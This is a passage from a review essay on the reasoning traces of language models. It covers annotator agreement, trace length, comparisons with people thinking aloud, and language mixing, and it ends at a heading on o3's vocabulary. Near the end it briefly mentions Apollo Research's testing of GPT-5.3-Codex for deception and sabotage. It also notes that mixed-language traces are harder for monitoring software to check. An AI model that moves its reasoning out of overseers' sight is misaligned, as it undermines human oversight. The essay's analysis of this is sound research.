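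*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* reports matches per 1,000 tokens, so longer traces don't automatically score higher, and repeats every calculation without counting "wait". Nobody has yet checked its list against hand labels, so the paper uses the counts only to compare experimental conditions, which seems the right use for them. Comparing models from different developers is much riskier, since one model may simply use a different word more often.

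### How well annotators agree

Human annotators, the obvious standard for checking these counts, don't agree very well either. Agreement between two annotators is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 segments as backtracking. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because both leave most segments unmarked. If they agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

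In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label the style of reasoning traces as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. They labelled 34 traces from a reasoning version of Qwen3 and 34 from a non-reasoning version told to reason step by step. Agreement between the annotators (kappa) was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. They disagreed mostly over whether a trace was formal or mixed. For example, one annotator chose formal and the other chose mixed for a trace arguing that if a power outage could be due to a storm or a fallen tree, it could be due to a storm.

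The annotators had also recorded whether each trace contained explicit logical language, everyday interpretation, or uncertainty. When Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these yes-or-no answers, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the non-reasoning one. They infer that the reasoning model's traces have clearer signals of style. This is plausible, though 34 traces per model is a small sample. The labels concern style, so the low kappas don't directly show that people disagree about backtracking.

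Agreement can be higher when the unit is a short passage. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), human annotators sorted 84 passages into eight kinds of operation. Their agreement was 0.666 on a version of kappa for more than two people. GPT-5 matched the majority's label on 64 of the 84. All the passages came from correct responses, which may be easier to label than incorrect traces that change direction repeatedly.

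Other studies measure agreement between language models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), three small models reached a kappa of 0.72 on single sentences. They disagreed mostly about whether admitting an error was a self-correction or a change of strategy, the distinction that matters most for counting backtracking. In *TRACES* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the larger GPT-4o was 0.601, but only 0.457 with a Llama model and 0.392 with a Mixtral model. *TRACES* takes this as support for using GPT-4o-mini as an annotator. I find that unconvincing, because two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge the same weakness in their study, which has no human labels.

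### Whether newer models write shorter traces

The evidence on trace length is mixed. Marjanović and Patel repeated part of their analysis on two models released after DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-235B wrote longer traces than DeepSeek-R1, with the same stages and the same "Wait" and "Hmm". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote much shorter traces without the reconstruction cycles. When asked to add three values of a function, Qwen3 reached 14/3 and then checked it several times, while gpt-oss wrote a few lines of algebra that could pass for a finished solution. For both models, correct traces were again shorter than wrong ones.

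Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's data can be used to compare two generations of Qwen models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B (2026), and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (2025).

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Median words, correct / wrong | GPQA accuracy | Median words, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 5,752 / 14,898 | 60.6% | 2,220 / 3,468 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.7% | 1,823 / 11,555 | 66.1% | 1,475 / 5,622 |
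| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.3% | 9,432 / 26,563 | 82.2% | 3,296 / 5,249 |

The newer Qwen model writes longer traces and is much more accurate. Its correct traces may be longer partly because they include hard problems that the older model got wrong. The 26,563 figure is based on only about 20 wrong traces. Phi-4-reasoning matches Qwen3-8B on AIME with correct traces a third as long, so trace length seems to depend at least as much on the developer's choices as on the release date.

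Developers can shorten traces when they want to, as Ant Group did with Ring-Zero. A trend towards shorter traces would therefore be evidence about what developers reward, and wouldn't show that models naturally become concise as they improve.

### Habits and causes

Counts are good evidence of a model's habits. If DeepSeek-R1 rechecks finished sums in trace after trace and gpt-oss rarely does, a reader can rely on that difference even if the labels are rough. A small difference between two models' backtracking rates is less reliable, particularly if each model labelled its own traces, as in the burst study.

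The origin of a habit is much harder to determine from a finished model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss differ in their pretraining data, example traces and rewards, and any of these could account for the missing "Wait". Counting more traces from the same model won't help, because the model produced them all after every stage of training was complete.

Counts also can't show how a habit affects the answer. Wrong traces contain more late backtracking, but the backtracking could be a cause of the error, a response to it, or a sign that the problem was hard. To find out whether a particular "wait" changes the answer, researchers have to edit the trace and let the model continue. They also need traces from the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out what the training contributed.

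## Comparisons with people thinking aloud

If a model checks its answer five times, a reader can't tell whether that is unusual without knowing how often a person would check. Some researchers have therefore recorded people thinking aloud while solving problems and labelled the transcripts with the same categories used for model traces. Others compare how long people and models take on the same questions, which doesn't require anyone to speak.

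### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, made the largest comparison. From research in cognitive science, they compiled a list of 28 elements of reasoning:

- four properties that sound reasoning should have throughout, such as logical coherence
- five ways of managing one's own thinking, including self-awareness (judging what one knows and can do), context awareness, goal management, and evaluation (judging whether the whole approach is working)
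- seven ways of organising information, such as by sequence or by cause
- twelve operations, including verification, backtracking, selective attention (picking out the details that matter) and forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal)

GPT-4.1 then labelled 192,212 traces, scoring each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Li and colleagues count 18 models, of which sixteen reasoned about text and one about audio. The eighteenth is a published set of 18,000 worked image problems rather than a model. Some of the problems came from older datasets, and the rest were written from templates and polished by language models.

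For the comparison with people, Li and colleagues wrote a much smaller set of 30 problems that need no expert knowledge. Ten were story problems with a calculable answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses with several defensible answers. They paid 240 people, recruited online, to solve some of the problems while thinking aloud. After excluding 19 transcripts with no real attempt, they had 1,346 transcripts from 236 people, with a median length of 326 words. Fifteen of the text models solved each problem once, giving 450 traces with a median length of 475 words. These traces are far shorter than the thousands of words that reasoning models write on competition mathematics.

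Longer texts contain more elements, so Li and colleagues adjusted each score by the logarithm of the text's length. The adjustment is small. A score of 1 becomes 1.02 for a median-length human transcript and 0.96 for a median-length model trace. They found that each doubling of a transcript's length adds about the same amount to its total score, which supports using the logarithm.

Every element in the human transcripts also appeared in the model traces. After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in the models, and sequential organisation scored 67% higher. The main exceptions were context awareness, which scored about 22% higher in people, and self-awareness, which scored 7.5% higher in people.

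One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. It addresses the reader as "you" and asks what is happening and what to do. One participant says slow replies feel personal because "timely texting is important to me". Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, writes about "the situation the user described" and breaks it into parts. Both conclude that the friends have different communication styles. The participant talks as if the problem were their own, while the model treats it as a request from someone else. This difference accounts for at least some of the participant's extra self-awareness.

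### How wrong answers differ

GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, judging 507 of the human transcripts correct and 836 wrong, with three undecided. The table gives the adjusted scores for five elements. The logical coherence and self-awareness figures for wrong model traces are calculated from the differences Li and colleagues report.

| Element | People, correct | People, wrong | Models, correct | Models, wrong |
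|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People's wrong transcripts are much less coherent than their correct ones, while model traces are nearly as coherent when they are wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may write locally consistent text by default, which would hide failures from readers. If so, a reader who judges reasoning by its coherence will catch many human mistakes but few of a model's.

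Wrong human transcripts score only slightly higher on self-awareness than correct ones, at 0.88 versus 0.82. But they score lower on most other elements, so self-awareness makes up 4.5 percentage points more of their total score. The five elements for managing one's own thinking together rise from 17% of the total in correct transcripts to 25% in wrong ones. Some of this increase comes from remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems."

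The grading method may account for part of the difference in coherence. The judge marked an answer wrong if it was worse than a reference answer, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for problems without a checkable answer. A rambling spoken answer can lose to a polished written one on presentation alone, so low coherence may be one reason a transcript was marked wrong.

The models' lower scores for checking in wrong traces are also hard to interpret. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found more backtracking in wrong traces, but their traces were much longer, and a score that stops at 2 can't reflect dozens of changes of course. Li and colleagues also pooled all 30 problems in their comparison. Judging by the averages, only about a fifth of the model traces were wrong. If most of these came from case analyses, they would contain little verification because there was nothing to recalculate.

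### Problems without a fixed answer

People and models both used fewer elements on case analyses than on story problems, 41% fewer for people and 26% fewer for models. Models also monitored themselves less on case analyses, but people did not. People's scores for goal management and self-awareness rose by 0.09 and 0.11, while the models' scores fell by 0.39 and 0.16. People verified and evaluated about as much as they did on story problems, while models did so much less.

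Li and colleagues conclude that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, while models do so when an answer can be checked. They link this to training that rewards verifiable answers. The explanation is plausible, since a habit of checking helps in such training only where a check is possible. But the human increases are small on a scale that runs to 2, and the model figures come from 150 traces. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other training stages. Six of the fifteen models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they partly copy that model's habits.

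### Where the reasoning starts

Li and colleagues also looked at the order in which the elements appear. In the large collection, the models most often began with forward chaining, building a solution before identifying what mattered in the problem. It was the first element in 36% of traces on routine calculations and 45% on diagnosis problems. The sequences most associated with success began instead with selective attention, which means picking out the relevant features. People usually began this way on diagnosis problems and case analyses.

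This is only a tendency, since more than half of the traces began some other way. It also doesn't hold for the matched story problems, where successful people and successful models both began with forward chaining. Marjanović and Patel found that DeepSeek-R1 opens by restating the question. That could be consistent with the tendency, because a model can restate a question without selecting anything from it.

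Li and colleagues tested whether order matters by putting instructions based on the successful sequences before new problems. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on the least structured problems, while the weakest five lost 3.6 points across all problems. The gain suggests that order matters, but some of it may reflect answers that became more like Claude's, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions as well as the reference answers for problems without a checkable answer.

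### Schoenfeld's episodes

According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), Alan Schoenfeld developed an older scheme for describing the order of people's reasoning from hundreds of hours of tapes of students thinking aloud about unfamiliar mathematics problems. It divides an attempt into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. The scheme separates what solvers know from how well they use it. For example, a student may know the right theorem but spend the whole session exploring a dead end.

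*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* applied Schoenfeld's scheme to model traces, and *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extended it to compare models. The second paper uses Schoenfeld's scheme rather than Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of kinds of thinking, because a ranking doesn't capture how solvers go back and forth between activities.

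*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained a classifier on labelled sentences from 15 models, using eight categories instead of six. It then examined a fine-tuning method that shortens traces. On AIME 2025, the shares of text devoted to implementing, exploring and verifying hardly changed. The shorter traces contained less of every activity, so a trace closer to human length does not necessarily have a more human mix of activities.

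These studies describe model traces in terms that researchers devised for students, but they don't compare the traces with new recordings of students. The unit of analysis is also much smaller. Schoenfeld's episodes follow the solver's changing goals, whereas the classifier labels each sentence using only that sentence and the one before it. That is too little context to tell whether "Try x = 3" starts an exploration or carries out a plan made twenty lines earlier.

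### How people search for 24

Wurgaft and colleagues' recordings of people playing the Game of 24 give a more detailed picture of human search. After removing unusable recordings, they had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. They turned each transcript into a graph, with a node for each set of numbers still available and an edge for each operation. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, someone who says "eight fours, thirty-two" moves from {4, 7, 8, 8} to {7, 8, 32}. Someone who says "I need a six, to go with the four" has set a subgoal, which the graph represents as an edge running backwards from 24.

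Claude 3.5 Sonnet built the graphs. To check them, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand and measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. Claude agreed with the humans somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Coding the 50 attempts by hand took more than eight hours. At that pace the full set would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude finished it in under two hours for $74. A program also checked for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and returned faulty graphs for correction.

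People tried addition most often, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, and tried division far less. Only 9% of attempts included a spoken subgoal, and 58% of participants never stated one. Most subgoals were pairs of numbers that multiply to 24, perhaps because there are only four such whole-number pairs. People also returned to the same short sequences of operations much more often than a program choosing legal moves at random, so they share some multi-step strategies.

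Players' unsuccessful attempts contained more operations than their successful ones, much as models write longer traces when they are wrong. But each round ended when the player found a solution or three minutes had passed, so anyone who failed had used the full three minutes. The extra operations may reflect this time limit more than how people reason when stuck.

### A model asked to sound like a student

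Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a model could imitate this kind of speech. They used 630 recorded remarks from ten university students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. At each step, they told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next remark. They gave the model either the student's previous remark alone or that remark plus wider context, including the problem and the tutor's feedback.

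The model's remarks were much longer than the students', with more elaborate sentences and slightly less varied vocabulary. When a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through the whole problem. Borchers and colleagues scored how similar the model's remarks were in meaning to what the students actually said next, with 1 meaning the same. The model scored only 0.16, and 0.19 with the wider context. The model's remarks also followed on from the preceding text much more closely than the students' did, and the extra context roughly doubled that difference.

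Borchers and colleagues also asked the model how likely the student was to get the next step right. The students succeeded about 36% of the time. The model's average estimate was 69%, rising to 83% with more context, and it was little better than chance at telling which steps would succeed. When it had to answer yes or no, it overestimated by less, about 6 points without the extra context and 20 with it. These are forecasts about a student, so they don't show how confident the model would be in its own reasoning.

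GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, and the researchers deliberately kept the prompt simple. Their results are therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek-R1's traces. They are more useful as evidence about the starting point, which is how a language model thinks aloud on request when no long reasoning trace has shaped its style. Borchers and colleagues attribute the results to training text full of expert solutions without hesitation or emotion, which fits Ruan and colleagues' account of web text as the end product of thinking. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, gave similar results.

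### Trace length and human solving time

Researchers can avoid interpreting words by measuring time instead. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compares the length of a model's traces with the time people took on the same questions. The published study covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

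For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between trace length and the time people took averaged 0.57 within a task, so trace length accounts for roughly a third of the variation in human time between questions of the same kind. The correlation between task averages was 0.97, but this is based on only a handful of points. Any system that writes little for a simple sum and a lot for a difficult puzzle would also get a high correlation here.

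*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found correlations between how much processing models do and how long people take that range from 0.34 to 0.89 across tasks. MIT News overstated this when it reported that the kinds of problem on which models do most processing are "the very same problems" that take people time. Marjanović and Patel found a similar but moderate relationship for questions about confusing sentences, where DeepSeek-R1's traces tended to be longer when fewer people answered correctly (rank correlation −0.54). The correlation was −0.60 for ordinary sentences, so the relationship doesn't depend on the confusing grammar.

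Longer questions could also produce part of the match, because people need time to read them and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested choices between possible explanations and found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and the time people took. After removing the effect of length, it still found a clear relationship between human time and the traces of gpt-oss-120b.

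Critics have mostly objected to what people infer from the correlation. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Vankov and colleagues noted that gpt-oss-120b writes at length about 2 + 2 and that changing its effort setting barely affected accuracy on five of six tasks. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, as a bird and a car may. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correspondence is real but doesn't show that people and models use the same procedure. That seems right, because almost any solver needs more steps for a harder problem.

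Hu and Wang then ran two gpt-oss models at three effort settings and found nearly the same correlation with human time at each. They take this as a sign that training fixes how a model distributes its effort. But the setting changed trace length only modestly, with almost no effect on arithmetic, and they had said beforehand that the test would be uninformative if trace length didn't change. Their other test, which compared easier and harder versions of sums, such as those without and with carrying, is more convincing. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a fixed habit of padding would not produce.

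Hu and Wang also cite a study of distilled models in which the average correlation between trace length and human difficulty was 0.64 for the original models and 0.34 for the distilled ones, although the distilled models still wrote long traces. This also affects how to read Li and colleagues' comparison, which includes several distilled models.

### Giving up and carrying on

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed three of the tasks to see what happens within a single question when an attempt goes badly, which correlations between questions don't reveal. On the grid puzzles, the rank correlations between trace length and human time were only 0.16 to 0.30. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas failed model traces were longer than successful ones. The ratio of successful to failed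 duration was about half as large for models as for people.

Wang's explanation is that some people stop early when they see little chance of success. Among failed human attempts, the quickest quarter made a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter made a median of 79. Some people evidently gave up, while others worked hard. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt than successful traces of similar length. On a task about relations between things, failed traces contained more repeated phrases instead.

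The pattern isn't universal. On intuitive questions, the difference for people was small and not statistically significant. On the relational task, successful attempts were longer for people, and for models too when Wang analysed them separately, although each model made only five to eight errors. Each model also produced only one trace per question, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by one model. Marjanović and Patel's repeated samples from DeepSeek-R1 show a difference in the same direction for that model. The human result depends more on the experiment's rules. In the Game of 24, players who failed had to stay until time ran out, so failure could not be quicker than success.

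### How fair the comparisons are

The same person speaks and writes differently. Ericsson and Simon argued that people leave practised steps unsaid, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why most elements score higher in model traces. It can't explain why self-awareness and context awareness score higher in people, which makes those results more interesting. Testing people who type their reasoning instead of speaking it would show how much of the difference in the other elements comes from the medium.

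The choice of people matters as much. In Li and colleagues' study, about 38% of the human answers were correct, compared with roughly 80% of the models' answers. The participants were members of the public, while many of the models had trained extensively on mathematics with checkable answers. Li and colleagues cite classic research in which physics experts identified the principles behind a problem before solving it, while novices relied on its surface features. This suggests that starting on a solution too early is also common among human beginners. None of these studies recorded strong mathematics contestants working on contest problems, who would be the closest human match for models trained on such problems.

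Using GPT-4.1 to label both kinds of text creates another difficulty, because it may detect logical coherence more easily in punctuated paragraphs than in automatic transcripts of speech. Li and colleagues developed their instructions using recordings from 18 people, which two human annotators had scored, so they didn't fit the labels to model prose alone, but format could still affect the results. One way to test this would be to rewrite some model traces as halting speech, without changing the steps, and label them again.

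Search graphs are less vulnerable to this problem, because multiplying eight by four is the same move whether a person mutters it or a model writes it out in a full sentence. Coding model traces on the same 200 puzzles as search graphs would allow a direct comparison of how people and models search.

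## Studies of language mixing

A trace may begin in English, continue in Chinese for a few sentences and then return to English. DeepSeek reported this switching in its DeepSeek-R1-Zero model but didn't say how often it happened, and the comparisons with people thinking aloud didn't measure it. Other researchers have since counted the switches and tested how preventing them affects accuracy.

### How often traces switch

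In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave twelve reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages and multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects in 15 languages. In the puzzles, the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Each puzzle has two to eight characters, and puzzles with more characters are harder.

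Wang and colleagues used software to identify the language of each line in a trace, then calculated the entropy of the languages' shares. Entropy is 0 if all lines are in the same language and rises as the shares become more even. A mix of 90% English lines and 10% Chinese lines gives 0.47 bits, and an even split between the two gives 1 bit. This method mostly misses a lone Chinese word in an English sentence, because each line gets one label. It also averages the shares over many traces before calculating entropy, so a model that wrote half its traces entirely in Arabic and half entirely in English would score 1 bit without ever switching languages within a trace.

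Traces for English and Chinese questions stayed mostly in the language of the question. Traces for Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions mixed in other languages much more, usually English or Chinese. On Arabic puzzles, a distilled model with 70 billion parameters mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. The final answers were mostly in the user's language.

Mixing also increased with difficulty. For the same distilled model, entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Science and mathematics questions produced more mixing than humanities questions, although the models were about as accurate on both. Some of that gap may exist because the software has trouble with lines made up mostly of symbols.

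Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found that models can abruptly stop reasoning in the requested language as problems get harder. They told models to reason in the language of the question and gave them mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. On Russian questions, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters switched away from Russian gradually, with the share of traces in Russian falling from 97.1% at the easiest level to 86.7% at the hardest. On Bengali questions, the share in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6% between the two easiest levels. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, had no such sudden drop, largely because it did not follow the instruction even at the easiest level. None of its traces for Arabic questions were in Arabic at any level.

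### Which training stage causes it

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from successive stages of training. (A different team compared model traces with think-aloud transcripts.) They used Chinese and English versions of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and ignored mathematical notation when counting language switches.

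| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch, Chinese version | Problems with a switch, English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary chat training | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes outcome-based reinforcement learning | 29.2% | 0.5% |
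| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary chat training | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm start and reinforcement learning | 27.1% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that pretraining text contains a little mixing, that fine-tuning on single-language answers suppresses it, and that reinforcement learning brings it back because it rewards only the result. The Qwen models fit this account well, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero doesn't. It should be the clearest case, since it had no warm start and no reward for staying in one language, yet it switched barely more often than DeepSeek-V3 and less often than DeepSeek-R1, which did have such a reward. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be due to their sampling method, which always took the most probable next token.

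They also examined successive checkpoints of a small distilled model during a GRPO run, this time on English problems. The share of responses containing a language switch rose from 25% at the start to 100% by step 1,800. Early on, mixed responses earned higher rewards than single-language ones (0.438 against 0.281), so GRPO would have reinforced them, including their foreign words. By step 1,200 the single-language responses were scoring higher (0.611 against 0.555), but mixing still spread to every response. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small sample, and no model in the table switches nearly that often on English problems.

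Li and colleagues call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary because the models in the table also differ in other stages of training. Imitation can increase mixing too. Wang and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.07 on the puzzles for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports how often non-Latin scripts appear in reasoning that is otherwise in English. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, or 55 in every 10,000, were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

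According to Apollo, the words often made sense as substitutes for English ones and were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A reader with a dictionary could therefore follow many of these sentences. The count leaves out French and Spanish words, which use the Latin script, and odd uses of English words, which also occur in OpenAI's traces. The increase over GPT-5 is about 34-fold, but OpenAI doesn't say which change in training produced it.

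### Restricting the script

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of language matters by blocking every token outside a chosen script while the model wrote its trace, then letting it write its answer freely. The table gives the average accuracy of three distilled models on the logic puzzles.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
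|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

The 70-billion-parameter model solved 33% of Hindi puzzles when it could write freely, 71% when limited to the Latin script, and 3% when limited to Devanagari, the script of Hindi. This supports reasoning in a language the model has practised, usually English. It doesn't support mixing languages in general, since allowing both Latin and Chinese characters gave lower averages than Latin alone for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese puzzles. An exception was the 32-billion-parameter model, which solved 81% of Arabic puzzles when it could use Arabic and Chinese characters, against 49% with Latin alone.

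About a quarter of the 70-billion-parameter model's unrestricted responses never reached an answer, so part of the gain on Hindi may have come from reaching one more often. The full DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 88% of the Hindi puzzles at every level without restriction, so the large gains may be specific to weaker models.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether the preference for English also appears inside the models. This technique converts a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into the token the model would produce if the calculation stopped there. For Hindi puzzles, these tokens were mostly in the Latin script, and Devanagari appeared only in the last layers. As puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose both in the intermediate layers and in the written trace. Across three models and two languages, the correlations between these two shares ranged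 from 0.72 to 0.996.

Each correlation is based on only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate. A model's internal states also tend to correspond to English words when it is writing English. Still, the match suggests that switching to English brings the trace closer to how the model already processes the problem.

### Forcing a single language

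Li and colleagues' experiment tests mixing more directly, because English and Chinese are both strong languages for QwQ-32B-Preview. The model solved 90.6% of the Chinese version of MATH500 when it could write freely. Blocking English words reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant net loss of 28 problems (p = 0.0017). The paper's abstract reports this drop but omits that it applies only to Chinese prompts. On English prompts the model hardly ever switched languages, so there was almost nothing to block.

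Li and colleagues got the opposite result on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when forced to write in Chinese than when free to choose its language. They think the model is stronger in Chinese on these questions, since it has probably seen many like them, but still switches to English out of habit.

Since language switches could help or hurt, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict a switch's effect from the model's internal state. To label the switches, they generated responses with and without a switch at a given point. A switch counted as beneficial if only the response with it was correct, harmful if only the response without it was correct, and neutral otherwise. Of 2,670 switches on the examination questions, about 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. The researchers then blocked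 or forced switches based on the probe's predictions.

Accuracy rose by only 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the examination questions. Each test set of examination questions had about 24 problems, so the 2.92-point gain, averaged over five random splits, is less than one extra correct answer per set.

Some switches will also be labeled helpful or harmful for reasons unrelated to language, because changing any word early in a long trace can change everything after it. Replacing a Chinese word with a Chinese synonym at the same points would show how much of the effect comes simply from changing a word.

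### Whether mixing is a strategy

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing is a deliberate strategy for improving complex reasoning. Some of the switches they describe do look useful. While converting a point to polar coordinates in a Chinese trace, QwQ-32B-Preview uses the English word "undefined" for division by zero. The word takes one token, while each Chinese alternative takes two and is more ambiguous. Other switches look like habits, such as writing "wait" or "Final Answer" in English in a Chinese trace. The model also sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck, but often still fails to solve the problem.

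The 5.6-point drop may instead come from blocking English, which pushes the model into unfamiliar text. A model that usually introduces a check with "wait" has had less training in continuing after the Chinese equivalent, so it may check less often or less well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hard constraint may itself reduce accuracy.

Instead of blocking words, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, started each trace with a sentence in the user's language promising to think in that language. With a distilled 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems in 11 languages, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% and lowered accuracy from 26% to 17%. On grade-school problems, where the model already used the requested language 94% of the time, accuracy rose slightly. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't depend on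 blocking words, and it appears where the model would otherwise have used another language.

Models can score higher on harder problems than on easier ones when they stop reasoning in the requested language. In the experiment by Shafique and Marchisio, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 4.5% of the easiest Swahili problems, where it reasoned mostly in Swahili, and 35.7% of problems at the next level, where it reasoned almost entirely in other languages. School word problems may depend more on understanding everyday Swahili than problems with more notation do, which could explain some of the rise. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model during training for reasoning in the language of the question reduced its accuracy, especially in languages with little training data.

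*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analyzes about 80,000 responses from three models and their fine-tuned variants. Responses with reasoning mainly in English were more likely to be correct than those with reasoning mainly in the language of the question, a difference that would raise a 50% chance of success to about 61%. Among mixed responses, accurate word choice and a more even balance of languages were associated with correct answers, and frequent switching with wrong ones. The analysis adjusts for differences between models and questions, but these results are still correlations.

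The best-supported conclusion is that switching helps when it takes a model out of a language it handles badly. The evidence that alternating between two strong languages helps is much weaker, since it comes mainly from MATH500 and the results on the examination questions contradict it. A fairer test would first train QwQ-32B-Preview to reason entirely in Chinese until such text was familiar to it, and then compare it with the original. Qi and colleagues tried something similar with Japanese, Thai and Telugu and still saw lower accuracy, but they used at most 250 training examples per language, which is probably too few.

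### How bilingual people switch

Mixing languages, which linguists call code-switching, is ordinary behaviour among multilingual people. They do it to quote someone in the original language, to repeat a point for emphasis, or to express identity. They also switch to a stronger language when they can't express something in a weaker one. Li and colleagues cite research on students in foreign-language classrooms who turn to their first language to solve problems.

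Lin and Jurgens analysed 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages and found that when models switch languages, they often translate the question into a language with more training data, or quote it in the original while reasoning in another. They compare this to bilingual people moving to their stronger language. Fine-tuning models only to translate sentences into English raised their accuracy on reasoning questions in low-resource languages by 1.7 points, which fits the idea that the switches work partly as translation.

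Models also mix languages differently from people. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese, which few speakers of those languages would choose and which probably reflects the training data. People also adjust their switching to listeners who share both languages, while a model may switch even when the user reads only one. None of these studies recorded bilingual people solving the same problems aloud, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'.

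Language mixing is weak evidence that models are developing a non-human language. The words in the examples above keep their ordinary meanings, and someone who reads both languages can follow the argument. Mixing does make a trace harder to check for users or monitoring software that can handle only one of the languages. Evidence of a non-human language would have to include words used with meanings they have in no human language, so that translating the trace wouldn't recover the argument. Lin and Jurgens did have a language model rate mixed traces for Burmese questions, and it found that they read smoothly but often used the wrong words. The models' poor Burmese is a simpler explanation than a new vocabulary.

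## Published transcripts from OpenAI and Anthropic models

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, are mostly in English, but they use a few words, including "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade", in ways that no English speaker would. OpenAI shows ordinary users only summaries of these traces, so outsiders can't sample them at random, as they can with DeepSeek-R1, and must rely on the excerpts and statistics that OpenAI and its testing partners publish.

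### The vocabulary of o3

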